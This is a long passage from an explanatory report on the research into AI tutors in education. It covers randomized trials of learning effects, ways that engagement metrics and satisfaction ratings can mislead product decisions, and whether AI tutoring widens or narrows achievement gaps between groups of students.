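In the year-long Tennessee trial, students seldom turned to Khanmigo after a mistake. In NUMI, however, the average student with the AI and the rule went through 2.3 walkthroughs in a single class, and 42 percent typed at least one serious mathematical message. An AI tutor that steps in after mistakes can therefore get students' attention, at least for one class period when the teacher has asked everyone to work silently and not to rush.

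### A chatbot that raised unaided scores

Even an ordinary chatbot does not always do harm. In the October 2026 version of *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, students had up to 35 minutes to read and write about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing. Those with ChatGPT scored 0.28 SD higher on an immediate unaided test. On a surprise test a week later, also without AI, they still scored 0.21 SD higher (p = 0.068), and graders rated a new essay they wrote without help 0.24 SD higher (p = 0.083).

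The later test is more trustworthy, both because of the delay and because some students broke the rules during the first test, which was more common in the group with AI. Excluding the students who admitted to this reduces the immediate gain to 0.15 SD. In the second session, nobody was caught breaking the rules or admitted to it.

A chatbot helped students at Middlebury College in Vermont, while a similar one harmed students in Turkey. One likely reason is what each chatbot replaced. The Turkish exam tested problem-solving, and students who copied answers skipped the only practice they would get. At Middlebury, the chatbot mostly replaced some of the writing. Students with access spent about 5 percentage points less of their time on writing and 4 points more on reading and searching, and the tests covered facts and concepts they could learn by reading. The Middlebury students were also older,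 attended a selective college, and could win money for correct answers.

Contractor and Reyes suggest that the effect depends on whether students use AI to explain things or to do the work. In the ChatGPT logs, they found that 61 percent of users had worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, 9 percent had it do the work for them, and most of the rest did both. A week later, students who had asked for explanations still scored 0.24 SD above the comparison group on the test, while those who had handed over the work scored 0.24 SD below it.

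This contrast is exploratory. Students chose how to use ChatGPT, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the topic. Nine percent of about 70 users is only about six students, so their apparent loss could easily be due to chance.

Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly steered people toward different uses of the same tool, for example by withholding answers or requiring them to take notes. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, including the Turkish trial. In four, steering people away from having the AI do the work raised later test scores. In the Turkish trial, students with the restricted tutor scored 0.18 SD higher than those with the open chatbot. Scores did not improve in the other two experiments, one of which used a more structured tutor and the other written advice on using AI.

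They also pooled 14 other experiments that gave people AI while they learned and then tested them without it. The average gain was 0.19 SD (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). The Turkish result is therefore a warning about one way of using AI, but a poor estimate of AI's usual effect. Like the single-sitting results, this average does not directly predict the effect of using AI for a school year.

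### When students get access

A teacher worried about copying might have students try the material alone before opening the AI tutor. Fischer and colleagues preregistered the prediction that this would work, then ran an experiment in Berlin. Students had 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. Some had the AI tutor throughout, some got it after 10 minutes, and some had only the text.

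The prediction was wrong. Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards than students who had only the text. Students who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.13 SD higher than the text-only group, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two tutor groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.066), so the experiment is stronger evidence that early access did no harm than that waiting did harm.

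According to the logs, students with immediate access still read for nearly six minutes on average before sending a first message, then asked more often as the session went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of messages as soon as the tutor became available. They may have been saving questions that would have been more useful to ask when they first got stuck.

This does not contradict the Turkish trial. The Berlin students had no exercises to hand in, so the tutor had none to complete for them. They could use it only to understand the text or prepare for the test, which paid 25 cents per correct answer. For work that students hand in, there is more evidence for limiting what the tutor gives away than for limiting when students can open it.

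### Practice at home since ChatGPT

In the laboratory, students with AI spent as long on the task as those without it, but at home students can use AI to finish sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper by Rismanchian and colleagues, looked for signs of this in ten years of records from ALEKS, a mathematics practice program. The records cover 3.2 million learning interactions.

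The researchers had no record of who used AI, so they compared two types of problem. Students can easily paste a word problem into a chatbot, but a problem that asks them to draw or move a graph on the screen is much harder to give to one. If students were using chatbots to get answers, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen more after ChatGPT's release than the time they spent on graph problems.

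The records show that over eleven quarters, learning time on the word problems fell by 26.9 percent among college students, 31.3 percent among high school students, and 9.0 percent among middle school students. It did not change detectably among fifth graders.

College students' placement test results suggest that faster work is not a sign of better learning, though a good explanation might reduce the time a student needs. According to FutureEd, scores on word problems fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. AccuTrain's *AI Is Eroding Math Skills with Faster Solutions and Lower Test Scores* reports that the odds of a correct answer on the supervised tests fell by about 25 percent, leaving a success rate of about 60 percent. That implies an earlier rate of about 67 percent, so the loss is about 7 percentage points. Results on graph problems did not get worse.

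The study cannot prove that AI was the cause, because the researchers could not see what else students had open on their screens. A general decline in mathematics after the pandemic would have affected graph problems too. Weaker reading could explain why results worsened only on word problems, but not why students became faster, or why they did better only when nobody was watching. Chatbots are the most plausible explanation for the whole pattern, but it is uncertain how much of the lost learning they account for.

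These findings change what forecasters should compare an AI tutor with, because many students without an official tutor already have an unofficial one that gives them answers. A restricted tutor that adds nothing to honest practice could still raise scores if students used it instead of copying answers, perhaps by about the 0.18 SD gap in Turkey. But the classes in Turkey could not open any other website, while a student at home who wants the answer can close the restricted tutor and ask ChatGPT. Estimates from before 2023 of what an hour of practice adds may also be too high for unsupervised homework, because some of the recorded practice is now copying.

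### A checklist for reading a trial

Four questions help to separate evidence of learning from evidence that an AI tutor is good at mathematics:

- Did students take the test without the AI? If not, the result should not change a forecast of learning at all. The maker of the restricted tutor in Turkey could have truthfully advertised that it more than doubled students' scores on practice problems.
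- How long after the practice did they take it? A test in the same session shows that students followed the material. A test a week later is better, though still far from an exam at the end of the year.
- What material did it cover? Problems that closely match the practice will show a larger gain than a broad exam. It also helps if the test includes a topic that students did not practise, as NUMI's did. If the AI group does better on that topic too, the groups may have differed from the start.
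- What did the comparison students have, and for how long? A trial against a textbook measures the software and the AI together, while a trial against the same software without the AI isolates what the AI adds. A trial against an open chatbot may mostly measure how much harm the chatbot does. In each case, both groups need the same amount of study time, unless saving time is part of what the tutor is supposed to do.

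## Checking whether the tutor is built to teach or to hold attention

Companies sell many AI tutors without evidence from trials, offering only figures on use, such as minutes per student, weekly return visits and student ratings. They often call these figures engagement and present them as a sign of learning. Students do have to use a tutor to learn from it. But companies also use these figures to decide how their products work, and the design that keeps students busiest may not teach them the most.

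### Four things called engagement

The word has at least four meanings in education:

- Time is how long students spend on the program, or how many exercises they get through.
- Return visits are how often they come back, for example the share of students who log in again the next week.
- Satisfaction is how much they enjoy the program and how much they think it helps.
- Mental effort is how hard they think about the material while they are there.

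A student can log an hour in the program by copying answers with almost no mental effort. Another may struggle through three hard problems, learn a lot and rate the program poorly.

Companies can track time, return visits and satisfaction every day because their servers log each session and pop-up questions collect ratings. Measuring learning requires a test taken without help, a comparison group and many students. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.02 SD difference in scores between two versions of a tutor, a company would have to test about 39,000 students per version. Comparing minutes of use can also require many students, but the company already has those records.

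The language-learning company Duolingo is always running hundreds of A/B tests, experiments that randomly give some users a changed version of the app. It also studies how learners do on standardized language tests, but writes that such studies "aren't helpful in conducting A/B tests on a daily basis." It therefore developed a measure called Time Spent Learning Well, which is meant to approximate how well the app teaches.

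How well a substitute measures learning depends on what it leaves out. When Duolingo tested leaderboards, learners started and completed more lessons, and the company counted this as "wins for both engagement and learning". Completing more lessons means more learning if each lesson still teaches as much as before, but it may not if learners competing for points pick the easiest lessons.

Small changes of this kind can add up. If a company adopts 20 changes in a row, each of which raises time on the program by 1 percent but lowers learning per hour by 2 percent, students end up spending 22 percent more time and learning about 19 percent less. Judged by time, all 20 changes would count as successes, and no affordable test of learning could detect the harm from any one of them. If the changes had not affected learning per hour, students would have learned 22 percent more. Testing on time is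 therefore safe only when the changes that attract students do not also lower learning per hour.

### A model of users who regret their choices

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows with a mathematical model that a company can make this mistake even if it sincerely wants to help its users. Companies usually assume that people who spend longer on a platform get more out of it. The model drops that assumption by dividing each user into an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a considered self, which weighs the whole visit against other uses of the time.

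The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered self.
- W is the value of spending that time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the considered self still has an interest in continuing.
- p is the probability that an item tempts the impulsive self to go on to the next one regardless.

A visit has two phases. While the considered self is interested, the user gains v − W per item on average. Once that interest ends, the user gains nothing more but may keep going on impulse, losing W each time. Adding the phases together gives:

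expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table applies the formulas to three versions of an app, with v set at 1.5 and W at 1.

| Version | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.90, p = 0) | 10 | 5 |
| More lasting interest (q = 0.93, p = 0) | about 14 | about 7 |
| Harder to put down (q = 0.90, p = 0.80) | 14 | 1 |

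Both changes lengthen the visit by about four items, but one makes the user better off and the other removes most of the benefit. A company that tracks only visit length cannot tell them apart. If the company keeps raising p, the net value falls to zero when visits reach about 15 items. Beyond that, the considered self decides not to open the app, and use drops suddenly from its highest level to nothing.

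Kleinberg and colleagues designed their model with social media in mind, and it needs adjusting for a tutor. In the model, impulse always makes users stay longer, but a student's impulse is often to give up on fractions and do something more fun. A streak or a leaderboard might then help students do what they had meant to do. Students in a scheduled lesson also can't leave when the tutor stops being worthwhile, so the company can't rely on falling use to detect this. And value to the user is not the same as learning. As in the model, though, longer sessions can have good or bad causes, and a company needs other information, such as test scores, to tell which.

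### How much extra use makes up for weaker teaching

Learning depends on both hours and the return per hour, so a less effective design can still win if students use it enough. Suppose design B is more attractive than design A but teaches less per hour. B produces more learning only if:

hours B / hours A > return per hour A / return per hour B

For example, students might spend 20 hours a year on design A and gain 0.004 SD per hour, for a total of 0.08 SD. They might spend 30 hours on design B, which has leaderboards and easier questions, but gain only 0.002 SD per hour, for a total of 0.06 SD. They would need to spend more than 40 hours on B to learn more than they do in 20 hours on A.

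When use is voluntary and very low, the rule favors the more attractive design. If children spend one hour a year on a demanding reading tutor, a version that got them to spend ten would teach them more even if they learned only a fifth as much per hour. In compulsory sessions, the timetable largely fixes the hours, so the ratio on the left is close to 1. A district should then choose the design that teaches more per hour. A game-like tutor may therefore suit homework but be a poor choice for a supervised class.

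The rule treats the amount students learn per hour as constant, which is reasonable over the modest range of hours that most students reach. The main difficulty is that makers usually know how many hours students spend with each design but seldom know how much they learn per hour.

### When satisfaction misleads

Students can give higher ratings to teaching that helps them less. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers and colleagues randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses to a lecture or to active instruction, in which they worked on problems themselves. Both groups got the same content and handouts, and the lecturers were experienced and highly rated. The students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less. According to The Hechinger Report, students in the lectures were also more likely to say they enjoyed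 the class and wished all their physics courses were taught that way. A repeat of the experiment the following semester had the same result.

Deslauriers and colleagues think that students took the extra effort of active learning as a sign that they were learning badly. An AI tutor that explains everything smoothly could earn high ratings for the same reason a good lecturer does.

Students do not always misjudge active teaching. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* reports a randomized crossover trial in which medical students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. These students already had a degree and a year of medical school, which may have made them better judges of their own learning. Satisfaction is thus an unreliable measure of learning, but companies should not assume that students learn less from a tutor they like more.

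Studies of AI tools show the same inconsistency. Walker and colleagues list an experiment in which 344 students aged 14 and 15 in England studied two texts by taking notes, using a chatbot, or doing both. Those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least, yet students preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026) compared AI feedback with a human educator's comments. College students found the AI's feedback clearer and more motivating but learned the same amount. Good ratings may still matter if they mean students will come back, but they don't justify raising an estimate of learning per hour.

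### When students do more and learn less

Developers often design AI tutors to encourage students and give hints before revealing an answer. *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 199 American college students recruited and paid online. The students worked through 13 tasks on how to combine words and pictures in teaching materials. After each response, half the students immediately got the correct answer with an explanation. The other half first got encouragement and hints, and saw the answer only if they still had trouble.

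| Measure | Hints first | Answer and explanation at once |
|---|---|---|
| Felt encouraged (out of 5) | 4.39 | 3.95 |
| Felt independent (out of 5) | 3.67 | 3.32 |
| Reported mental effort (out of 9) | 6.84 | 6.17 |
| Tasks with three or more submissions | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Minutes on the tasks | 31.1 | 29.3 |
| Final test, adjusted for the first test (out of 20) | 10.40 | 11.24 |

The hints-first version did as well or better on every measure of engagement, although the difference in minutes could be due to chance. But its students scored 0.84 points lower on the test (roughly 0.3 SD), so a company running an A/B test on engagement would have chosen the version that was worse for learning.

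Cao and colleagues suspect that some students rushed through the hints to reach the answer. Students who submitted more often did tend to score lower, but those who found the material hard would also have needed more attempts. The higher reported effort does not prove deeper thinking either, since students may have spent it working out what the hints meant.

This seems to contradict the trial in Turkey, where students did better with a tutor that withheld answers than with an open chatbot. But the Turkish students could ask the open chatbot for a solution before trying the problem. Here, everyone had to submit a response first, so the explanation couldn't replace an attempt. The test also came straight after the tasks, and hints might do better on a delayed test or with harder problems. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a tutor teaches better because it makes students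 wait.

Too many questions can also drive students away. A tutor who supervised LearnLM, quoted in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, said that frustrated students often "lost complete interest in the question."

A pilot at Dartmouth College suggests that the type of question can also matter. *Balancing Efficacy and Engagement in Interactive Texts* (Bard, 2026) describes an optional online textbook for three sections of an introductory statistics course, which began with 151 students. Each lesson ended with a short quiz. At first, the quizzes included both multiple-choice questions and written questions that a language model graded. Students complained that the grader was rigid and discouraging, so the quizzes in the second part of the course were only multiple-choice. After seeing the exam results, Bard brought the written questions back for the third part.

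| Part of the course | Quiz format | Lesson quizzes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive statistics | Multiple-choice and written | 49.6% |
| Probability and sampling | Multiple-choice only | 58.8% |
| Statistical inference | Multiple-choice and written | 33.4% |

In the first part, among students who completed at least one quiz, each additional quiz was associated with 1.4 more points out of 100 on the midterm exam. In the second part, it was associated with 0.3 fewer points, effectively no relationship. Students did not seem to notice much difference. In small in-class surveys, 94 percent said after the first midterm that the platform helped them remember more, and 97 percent said so after the second. But the share who agreed that it prepared them adequately for the exam fell from 79 to 61 percent.

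The multiple-choice quizzes had a completion rate about 1.19 times that of the first mixed ones. By the break-even rule, they were the better choice only if a mixed quiz taught less than 1.19 times as much as a multiple-choice one. Bard thinks written questions taught far more, but this cannot be confirmed from the pilot because the formats were not randomly assigned, the topics differed, and a separate review quiz was introduced at the same time as the multiple-choice format. Students who completed more quizzes may also have been the stronger ones. Completion may have fallen in the third part partly because students were busy or tired by the end of term.

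Higher completion also did not raise scores in a randomized trial with 874 teachers who used ASSISTments, a mathematics homework program. Walker and colleagues report that students started and finished more assignments when their teachers could get AI summaries of their work, but class scores on the assignments did not improve. Weaker students may have made up much of the increase, which would have lowered the class average and hidden some learning.

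### When engagement and learning rise together

The best evidence that a tutor can increase both comes from a five-month Python course in Taipei. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned students in ten high schools to one of two versions of the same platform. Both versions had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which was instructed not to give away answers until students had made a real effort. One version gave practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while the other chose the difficulty of each problem for the individual student.

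Older practice software makes these choices by recording whether each answer is right or wrong. That works badly for programming, because beginners seldom get their code right on the first try, and an answer counts as wrong even if its only fault is a missing bracket. The Taipei program instead estimated how well each student would do at the start of a topic, how fast they were learning, and the highest level they could reach with practice. It revised these estimates using a language model's judgments of how many serious attempts the student made and how good their questions to the chatbot were. It then simulated many sequences of problems, picked the one with the best predicted performance, and gave the student the first problem in it.

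Students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam with no devices allowed (95 percent confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.28). The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants. It excludes students who dropped out or were flagged for cheating, among others, but dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

Both groups completed about the same number of problems. Students with the adaptive sequence spent more time on them, made more attempts, and had conversations with the chatbot that a language model rated as better. In a statistical analysis, the extra time could account for the entire gain. Chung and colleagues caution that the extra time may not have caused the gain, because they randomized the order of the problems, not the time students spent. Well-chosen problems might have both taught more and taken longer.

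Either way, the program chose problems to improve predicted performance, and the extra time was a by-product. So the trial does not show that a company could get the same gain by trying to increase time directly, for instance by adding a leaderboard to the fixed sequence.

Smaller or weaker studies also found that learning and engagement rose together. Google's Learn Your Way turns textbook material into interactive lessons with quizzes and feedback. *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 58 American high school students. Those who used it scored higher than students with a digital textbook, both immediately and three to seven days later, and liked the experience more. *The Double-Edged Sword of AI* (Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte, 2025) randomly assigned 2,440 Belgian secondary students to a tax lesson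 with a chatbot built for their curriculum, a general chatbot, or no chatbot. The paper reports that the curriculum chatbot raised completion by 9.7 percentage points and test scores slightly. But only a quarter of the students took the final test, and the paper gives the score gain as 0.06 SD in one place and 0.036 in another, so it is weak evidence that learning and engagement rise together.

### Measuring mental effort from conversations

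Mental effort is the kind of engagement most directly linked to learning, and chat records make it easier to measure. In *Cognitive Engagement in GenAI Tutor Conversations* (2025), Weatherholtz, Hill and colleagues, all at Khan Academy, used a language model to sort about 200,000 conversations with Khanmigo into categories. In a passive conversation, the student guesses, fishes for the answer or types things like "idk". In an active one, the student carries out the steps the tutor suggests. In a constructive one, the student adds something new, such as an explanation or a specific question. The model agreed with a human expert on 87 to 94 percent of judgments.

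Passive conversations made up 72 percent of the total, active ones 22 percent and constructive ones 0.7 percent, and the rest were off topic. The researchers then compared longer conversations by the same student, adjusting for the skill and the student's earlier work on it. Students were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to get the next question on that skill right after an active conversation than after a passive one. They were about 10 points more likely to get it right after a constructive conversation, but there were too few of these to tell whether they were better than active ones.

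This is a more useful product measure than minutes, because it separates a student who is reasoning from one who is waiting for the answer. But it has not been shown to predict unaided learning. Students used the tutor again on about two-thirds of the next questions, so some of the apparent gain may come from the tutor's continued help. A student may also think harder on a day when the topic makes sense, and would then have done better on the next question anyway.

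The measure could also become less reliable once Khan Academy tries to raise it. A tutor could turn passive conversations into active ones by asking for more small calculations, without improving students' understanding. A test that students occasionally take without help would show whether a higher score still goes with more learning.

### What makers publish, and a missing trial

Makers of tutors and learning apps publish very different things as success:

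| Maker or product | Published measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Duolingo | Lessons completed, time spent learning well, and language test scores | Whether versions that raise use also raise test scores |
| Khanmigo | Share of conversations with active or constructive thinking, and success on the next question | Whether students could succeed without the tutor |
| LearnLM on Eedi's platform | Success on the first question of the next unit | Whether the AI would do as well without a human supervisor |
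| Learn Your Way | Test scores up to a week later, and student ratings | Whether a gain among 58 students would last a school year |
| Goblins | Share of students who solve at least two problems a week, and their scores on a year-end test | Whether those students would have scored higher anyway |

Duolingo says it aims both to keep learners using its app and to teach them. Its handbook describes the app as "sticky in the short-term and transformative in the long-term," and the company explains that it prioritizes keeping users because learning a language takes regular practice over a long time. *How Duolingo's AI Learns What You Need to Learn*, written by Duolingo staff for IEEE Spectrum, recognizes that these aims can conflict, since easy material may keep learners engaged without challenging them as much. It says the company's software is designed to set a level of difficulty between boredom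 and frustration.

Even product measures can move in opposite directions. *Lessons From The Green Owl*, a former employee's account, describes how Duolingo replaced a system that penalized mistakes with one that limits how much people can do before they must wait or pay. Active users and subscription sales rose, but total time spent learning fell. The company had expected some initial losses because it had tuned the old system through hundreds of experiments. This is one person's recollection, but it shows that growth in users or revenue does not guarantee that people practice more, let alone learn more.

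A direct test would randomly assign students to one of two versions of a tutor, one tuned to maximize time spent or return visits and the other to maximize learning, then give both groups the same test without help. There is no known trial of this kind, at Duolingo or anywhere else. *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) describes a tutor designed to account for both engagement and learning. Its algorithm considers how likely a learner is to stay engaged and starts with easier material so that learners will complete a 28-day course. The paper compares the learning paths this tutor recommends with those from a version that ignores engagement, but that comparison cannot show which version's students would score higher.

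Large companies are best placed to run the missing trial, since few districts could recruit 39,000 students per version. A smaller study could still rank two designs by testing students on exactly what they had practised, but it could not predict the gain on a state exam. Cao and colleagues found a difference this way with only 199 people.

Until a maker can supply that evidence, the best way to judge the value of a rise in use is to look at why use rose. If a school adds a supervised session and the software stays the same, it is reasonable to assume that the extra time will produce the same gain per hour. If use rises because the maker added rewards or made the questions easier, the gain per hour may have changed too. Suppose a redesign increases practice from 7 hours a year to 10.5. At 0.0072 SD per hour, the forecast gain would rise from 0.05 to about 0.076 SD. If the redesign also cut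 the gain per hour by a third, the whole improvement would disappear, and with a larger cut students would gain less than before the redesign. A district can ask the maker which measure it uses to decide whether to go ahead with a change to the tutor, and whether it has ever dropped a change that raised use but lowered scores on an unaided test.

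## Working out who gains and who falls behind

An average gain of 0.05 SD could mean that every student learned slightly more, or that the strongest students learned a lot more and the rest gained nothing. Supporters of AI tutors expect them to narrow the gap between richer and poorer students, because rich families can already pay for a human tutor. Critics expect the gap to widen. A forecaster can make progress on this disagreement by splitting the change in the gap into parts and estimating each one.

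### Three parts of a gap

A group's average gain is the product of three numbers:

group's gain = share with access × hours per student with access × gain per hour

The change in the gap is the gain of the group that started ahead minus the gain of the group that started behind.

The table describes an invented district where students who are already strong in mathematics practise for 40 hours a year and gain 0.006 SD per hour. Weaker students practise for 10 hours and gain 0.004 SD per hour. The first row shows the result if everyone has access, and the other rows change one thing at a time.

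| Case | Stronger students gain | Weaker students gain | Gap widens by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours against 10 | 0.24 SD | 0.04 SD | 0.20 SD |
| The same, but half the weaker students have no device | 0.24 SD | 0.02 SD | 0.22 SD |
| 25 hours each | 0.15 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.05 SD |
| 40 hours each | 0.24 SD | 0.16 SD | 0.08 SD |
| 40 hours against 60 | 0.24 SD | 0.24 SD | 0 |

In the first case, the program helps both groups but widens the gap between them by a fifth of a standard deviation. A company's claim that weaker students benefited and a critic's claim that inequality grew would both be true.

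If both groups practise for 25 hours, the gap widens by three-quarters less, but partly because the stronger students are held back. If both practise for 40 hours instead, the gap ends up slightly wider, yet the weaker students learn more and nobody loses. A district that judged the program only by the gap would pick the worse option. As long as weaker students gain less per hour, the gap will grow even with equal hours. They would need 60 hours to keep up, and the extra 20 would have to come from other lessons or free time.

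### Who takes up an offer

Access is the easiest of the three parts for a school to equalize, because the school can buy devices and accounts. Doing so still costs money where schools have little equipment.

Use is harder to equalize, even when a program is free. John Hansen and Justin Reich studied 68 online courses from Harvard and MIT in *Democratizing Education?* (2015). American participants tended to live in richer and better-educated neighborhoods than the average resident. Among those who registered, students from better-off backgrounds were also more likely to earn a certificate.

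Optional tutoring had a similar problem in one American school system. In *The inequity of opt-in educational resources*, Robinson, Bisht and Loeb (2025) followed 4,763 students in grades 6 to 12 who had access to on-demand online tutoring. Only 19 percent of those given no special encouragement ever logged in. According to *Supplementary Materials for The inequity of opt-in educational resources*, 22.7 percent of students who had passed all their courses the previous fall logged in, compared with 11.6 percent of those who had not. Students who qualified for free or reduced-price lunches were as likely to log in as other students, so use differed by past achievement but not by family income.

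The researchers also randomly assigned some families to receive messages about the tutoring. Messages to students alone did not raise use, but messages to both parents and students raised it by 46 percent. The share who logged in rose by about 14 percentage points among the students who most needed help, those who had not passed all their courses, and by about 4.5 points among the others, which was enough to close the divide. But this counts anyone who logged in even once. Students whose parents also got messages averaged only 0.7 more sessions than students who got them alone, too few to make much difference to what they learned.

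AI tutors could attract a different mix of students, since asking a chatbot for help is less embarrassing than asking a person. At the University of Maryland, Liu and colleagues found that students in the bottom quarter by high school grades were generally more likely to use the assistant than students with better grades, although not all the differences were statistically significant. Hispanic students used it more than white students. Using it more was not clearly an advantage, because students mostly wanted quick answers.

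The largest study of this question, *Not All Students Engage Alike* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also found no simple divide in how much students used an AI tutor. It covered 11,406 students in 200 classes at ten universities and colleges, who had access to the same tutor for a semester. About 61 percent tried it. Students at highly selective institutions were no more likely than others to try it, and they did not use it more often.

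Students at selective and less selective institutions used it differently. Chen and colleagues sorted conversations by features such as length, copied questions and requests for explanations. At selective institutions, 19.4 percent of sessions were long conversations with many questions aimed at understanding, compared with 12.4 percent elsewhere. At less selective institutions, 37 percent of sessions took place just before exams, compared with 11 percent at selective ones. Habits also tended to persist. After a session of copying in questions or asking for answers, a student's next session was of the same kind 47 percent of the time.

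These figures come from the classes that used the tutor most, so they could miss a divide in classes where few students use it. Only three of the ten institutions were highly selective, and one of them with unusual courses or exam rules could account for much of the difference. The study suggests that students at selective institutions may get more from each session, but it doesn't show that they learned more, because it included no grades.

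### What an hour teaches

The best evidence on gains per hour comes from practice on Khan Academy without an AI tutor. *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* reports that higher-achieving students benefited most, partly because they spent more time on the program and worked through more skills. Emma Brunskill told Stanford University that when the researchers measured progress by skills mastered instead of time, students who started at different levels benefited more equally.

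This suggests splitting the gain per hour in two:

gain per hour = skills mastered per hour × gain per skill

Suppose that every student in the invented district gains 0.002 SD from each skill mastered, and that stronger students master three skills an hour while weaker ones master two. Their gains per hour are then 0.006 and 0.004 SD, as before. The weaker students gain as much from each skill but take longer to master it. The gap will therefore widen if a teacher assigns everyone the same number of minutes, but not if the teacher assigns everyone the same number of skills and the slower students get the extra time they need.

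An AI tutor could help struggling students get past the point where they are stuck, but the evidence so far is thin. NUMI's tutor helped students recover from mistakes but slowed them down. ASSISTments is a more encouraging precedent, because weaker students gained more from it.

### What trials found for different students

Three trials described earlier compared groups of students in enough detail to be useful, and their results point in different directions.

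| Trial | Comparison | Result | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Sierra Leone | Starting mathematics score | Effect 0.195 SD larger for each extra SD of starting score | 95 percent interval from 0.074 to 0.315 |
| Adaptive practice, Taiwan | Beginners against students who already knew some Python | 0.215 against 0.008 SD | Standard error of the difference about 0.14 |
| Adaptive practice, Taiwan | Less selective against more selective schools | 0.173 against 0.039 SD | Standard error of the difference about 0.15 |
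| Course assistant, Maryland | First-generation students against others | Estimated loss in grades more than twice as large | The average loss across all courses is itself uncertain |

The Sierra Leone result is the clearest evidence that an AI tutor can widen the gap between stronger and weaker students. *Teaching with Gemini* estimates a gain of 0.25 SD for a student at the midpoint of the starting scale. Based on the slope in the table, a student one unit above that point would gain about 0.45 SD, and a student one unit below it about 0.06 SD. All the students had the same number of scheduled lessons, so unequal access or willingness to log in is unlikely to explain much of the difference. The weaker students apparently learned less from each lesson.

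Google's team suspects that motivation, familiarity with computers and reading ability hold weaker students back. Its results don't support the explanation based on reading ability, because the effect did not vary noticeably with students' starting English reading scores. Working in pairs may have hidden a reading problem, since one student could read for both. It may also have let the stronger partner do most of the thinking.

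Both groups in the Taiwan trial by Chung and colleagues had the same chatbot, so the trial shows who benefits when software chooses the next problem, not who benefits from an AI tutor. Beginners had the most to gain, because a fixed sequence can move too fast or too slowly for them, while students who already knew Python may have had little left to learn from an introductory course. Beginners in programming can also be excellent students from rich families, so the result by type of school is more relevant to inequality, though it is less certain.

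The Maryland result would be the most worrying if it were sound, because first-generation students, whose parents did not go to college, already face more obstacles. But if differences between instructors explain the average loss, they could also explain why first-generation students had a larger one, for example if more of these students happened to have strict graders. Liu and colleagues describe other differences between groups in the effects as generally limited.

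In the World Bank's after-school program in Nigeria, students at all starting levels benefited, but girls gained more than boys, and students with better earlier results gained more than those with worse ones. The program may have narrowed the gap between girls and boys while widening the gap between stronger and weaker students. In Sierra Leone, the estimated effect was also larger for girls, by 0.083 SD, but the standard error was 0.093, so this is not evidence of a real difference.

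In two studies, older software helped students across the range of achievement. In the Delhi trial of Mindspark, weak and strong students gained about the same amount in standard deviations, so the software did not narrow the gap between them. But the weakest students were learning almost nothing without the program, so the same gain was a far larger improvement on their usual progress. Oreopoulos and colleagues also found gains across achievement levels in the supervised Khan Academy program in India.

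### Why subgroup results are fragile

A trial large enough to measure an average effect is usually too small to compare effects between groups. Suppose the average effect has a standard error of 0.05 SD. If the researchers split the students into two equal groups, the standard error is about 0.07 for the effect in each group and 0.10 for the difference between the two effects. They would need four times as many students to measure that difference as precisely as the average.

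Even very large projects have this limit. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that when university instructors built AI tools for their own classes, learning rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the class level. According to the paper, the trial could not distinguish the effects of different tools or settings.

In the Taiwanese results, the gain for beginners was statistically significant (p = 0.012) and the gain for experienced students was not (p = 0.941). Showing that the program affects the two groups differently requires testing the difference between the two gains, and comparing their significance instead is a common mistake. The p-values imply a difference of about 0.21 SD with a standard error of about 0.14, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large roughly one time in eight. Chung and colleagues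 write that direct tests of the differences gave consistent results, so the pattern may well be real, but the evidence isn't strong enough to justify forecasting no gain for experienced students.

The two Taiwanese comparisons may also overlap. If less selective schools had more beginners, the larger gains in those schools and among beginners could be the same finding counted twice.

Researchers can also split a sample in many ways. If a program affects everyone equally and researchers test five independent splits at the usual 5 percent level, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one will show a significant difference between groups. Google's team compared students by starting mathematics level, starting reading level, sex, age and grade. The result for starting mathematics level (p = 0.002) remains significant after a correction for five tests.

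However, the difference between grades in the same trial was about as strong statistically, and it is hard to believe that it holds generally. The estimated effect was −0.08 SD in seventh grade and 0.35 SD in eighth, although both grades studied the same topics with the same software. Seventh grade had only 16 classes, which should make its estimate less precise, yet its standard error was 0.037, a third of the standard error for all 48 classes. Either those 16 classes were unusually alike, or the standard method of calculating the error was unreliable with so few classes. If eighth graders started with higher scores, some of the advantage of stronger students could come from whatever made the eighth-grade classes more successful.

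A forecaster should therefore pull each group's result toward the trial's average, using the same shrinkage formula as for whole trials. In Taiwan, the average was 0.15 SD. If the groups' true effects typically lie within about 0.05 SD of that average, the estimate for beginners falls from 0.215 to about 0.17 SD, and the estimate for experienced students rises from 0.008 to about 0.12 SD. A district could still give beginners priority if places were limited, but it would have little reason to exclude anyone else.

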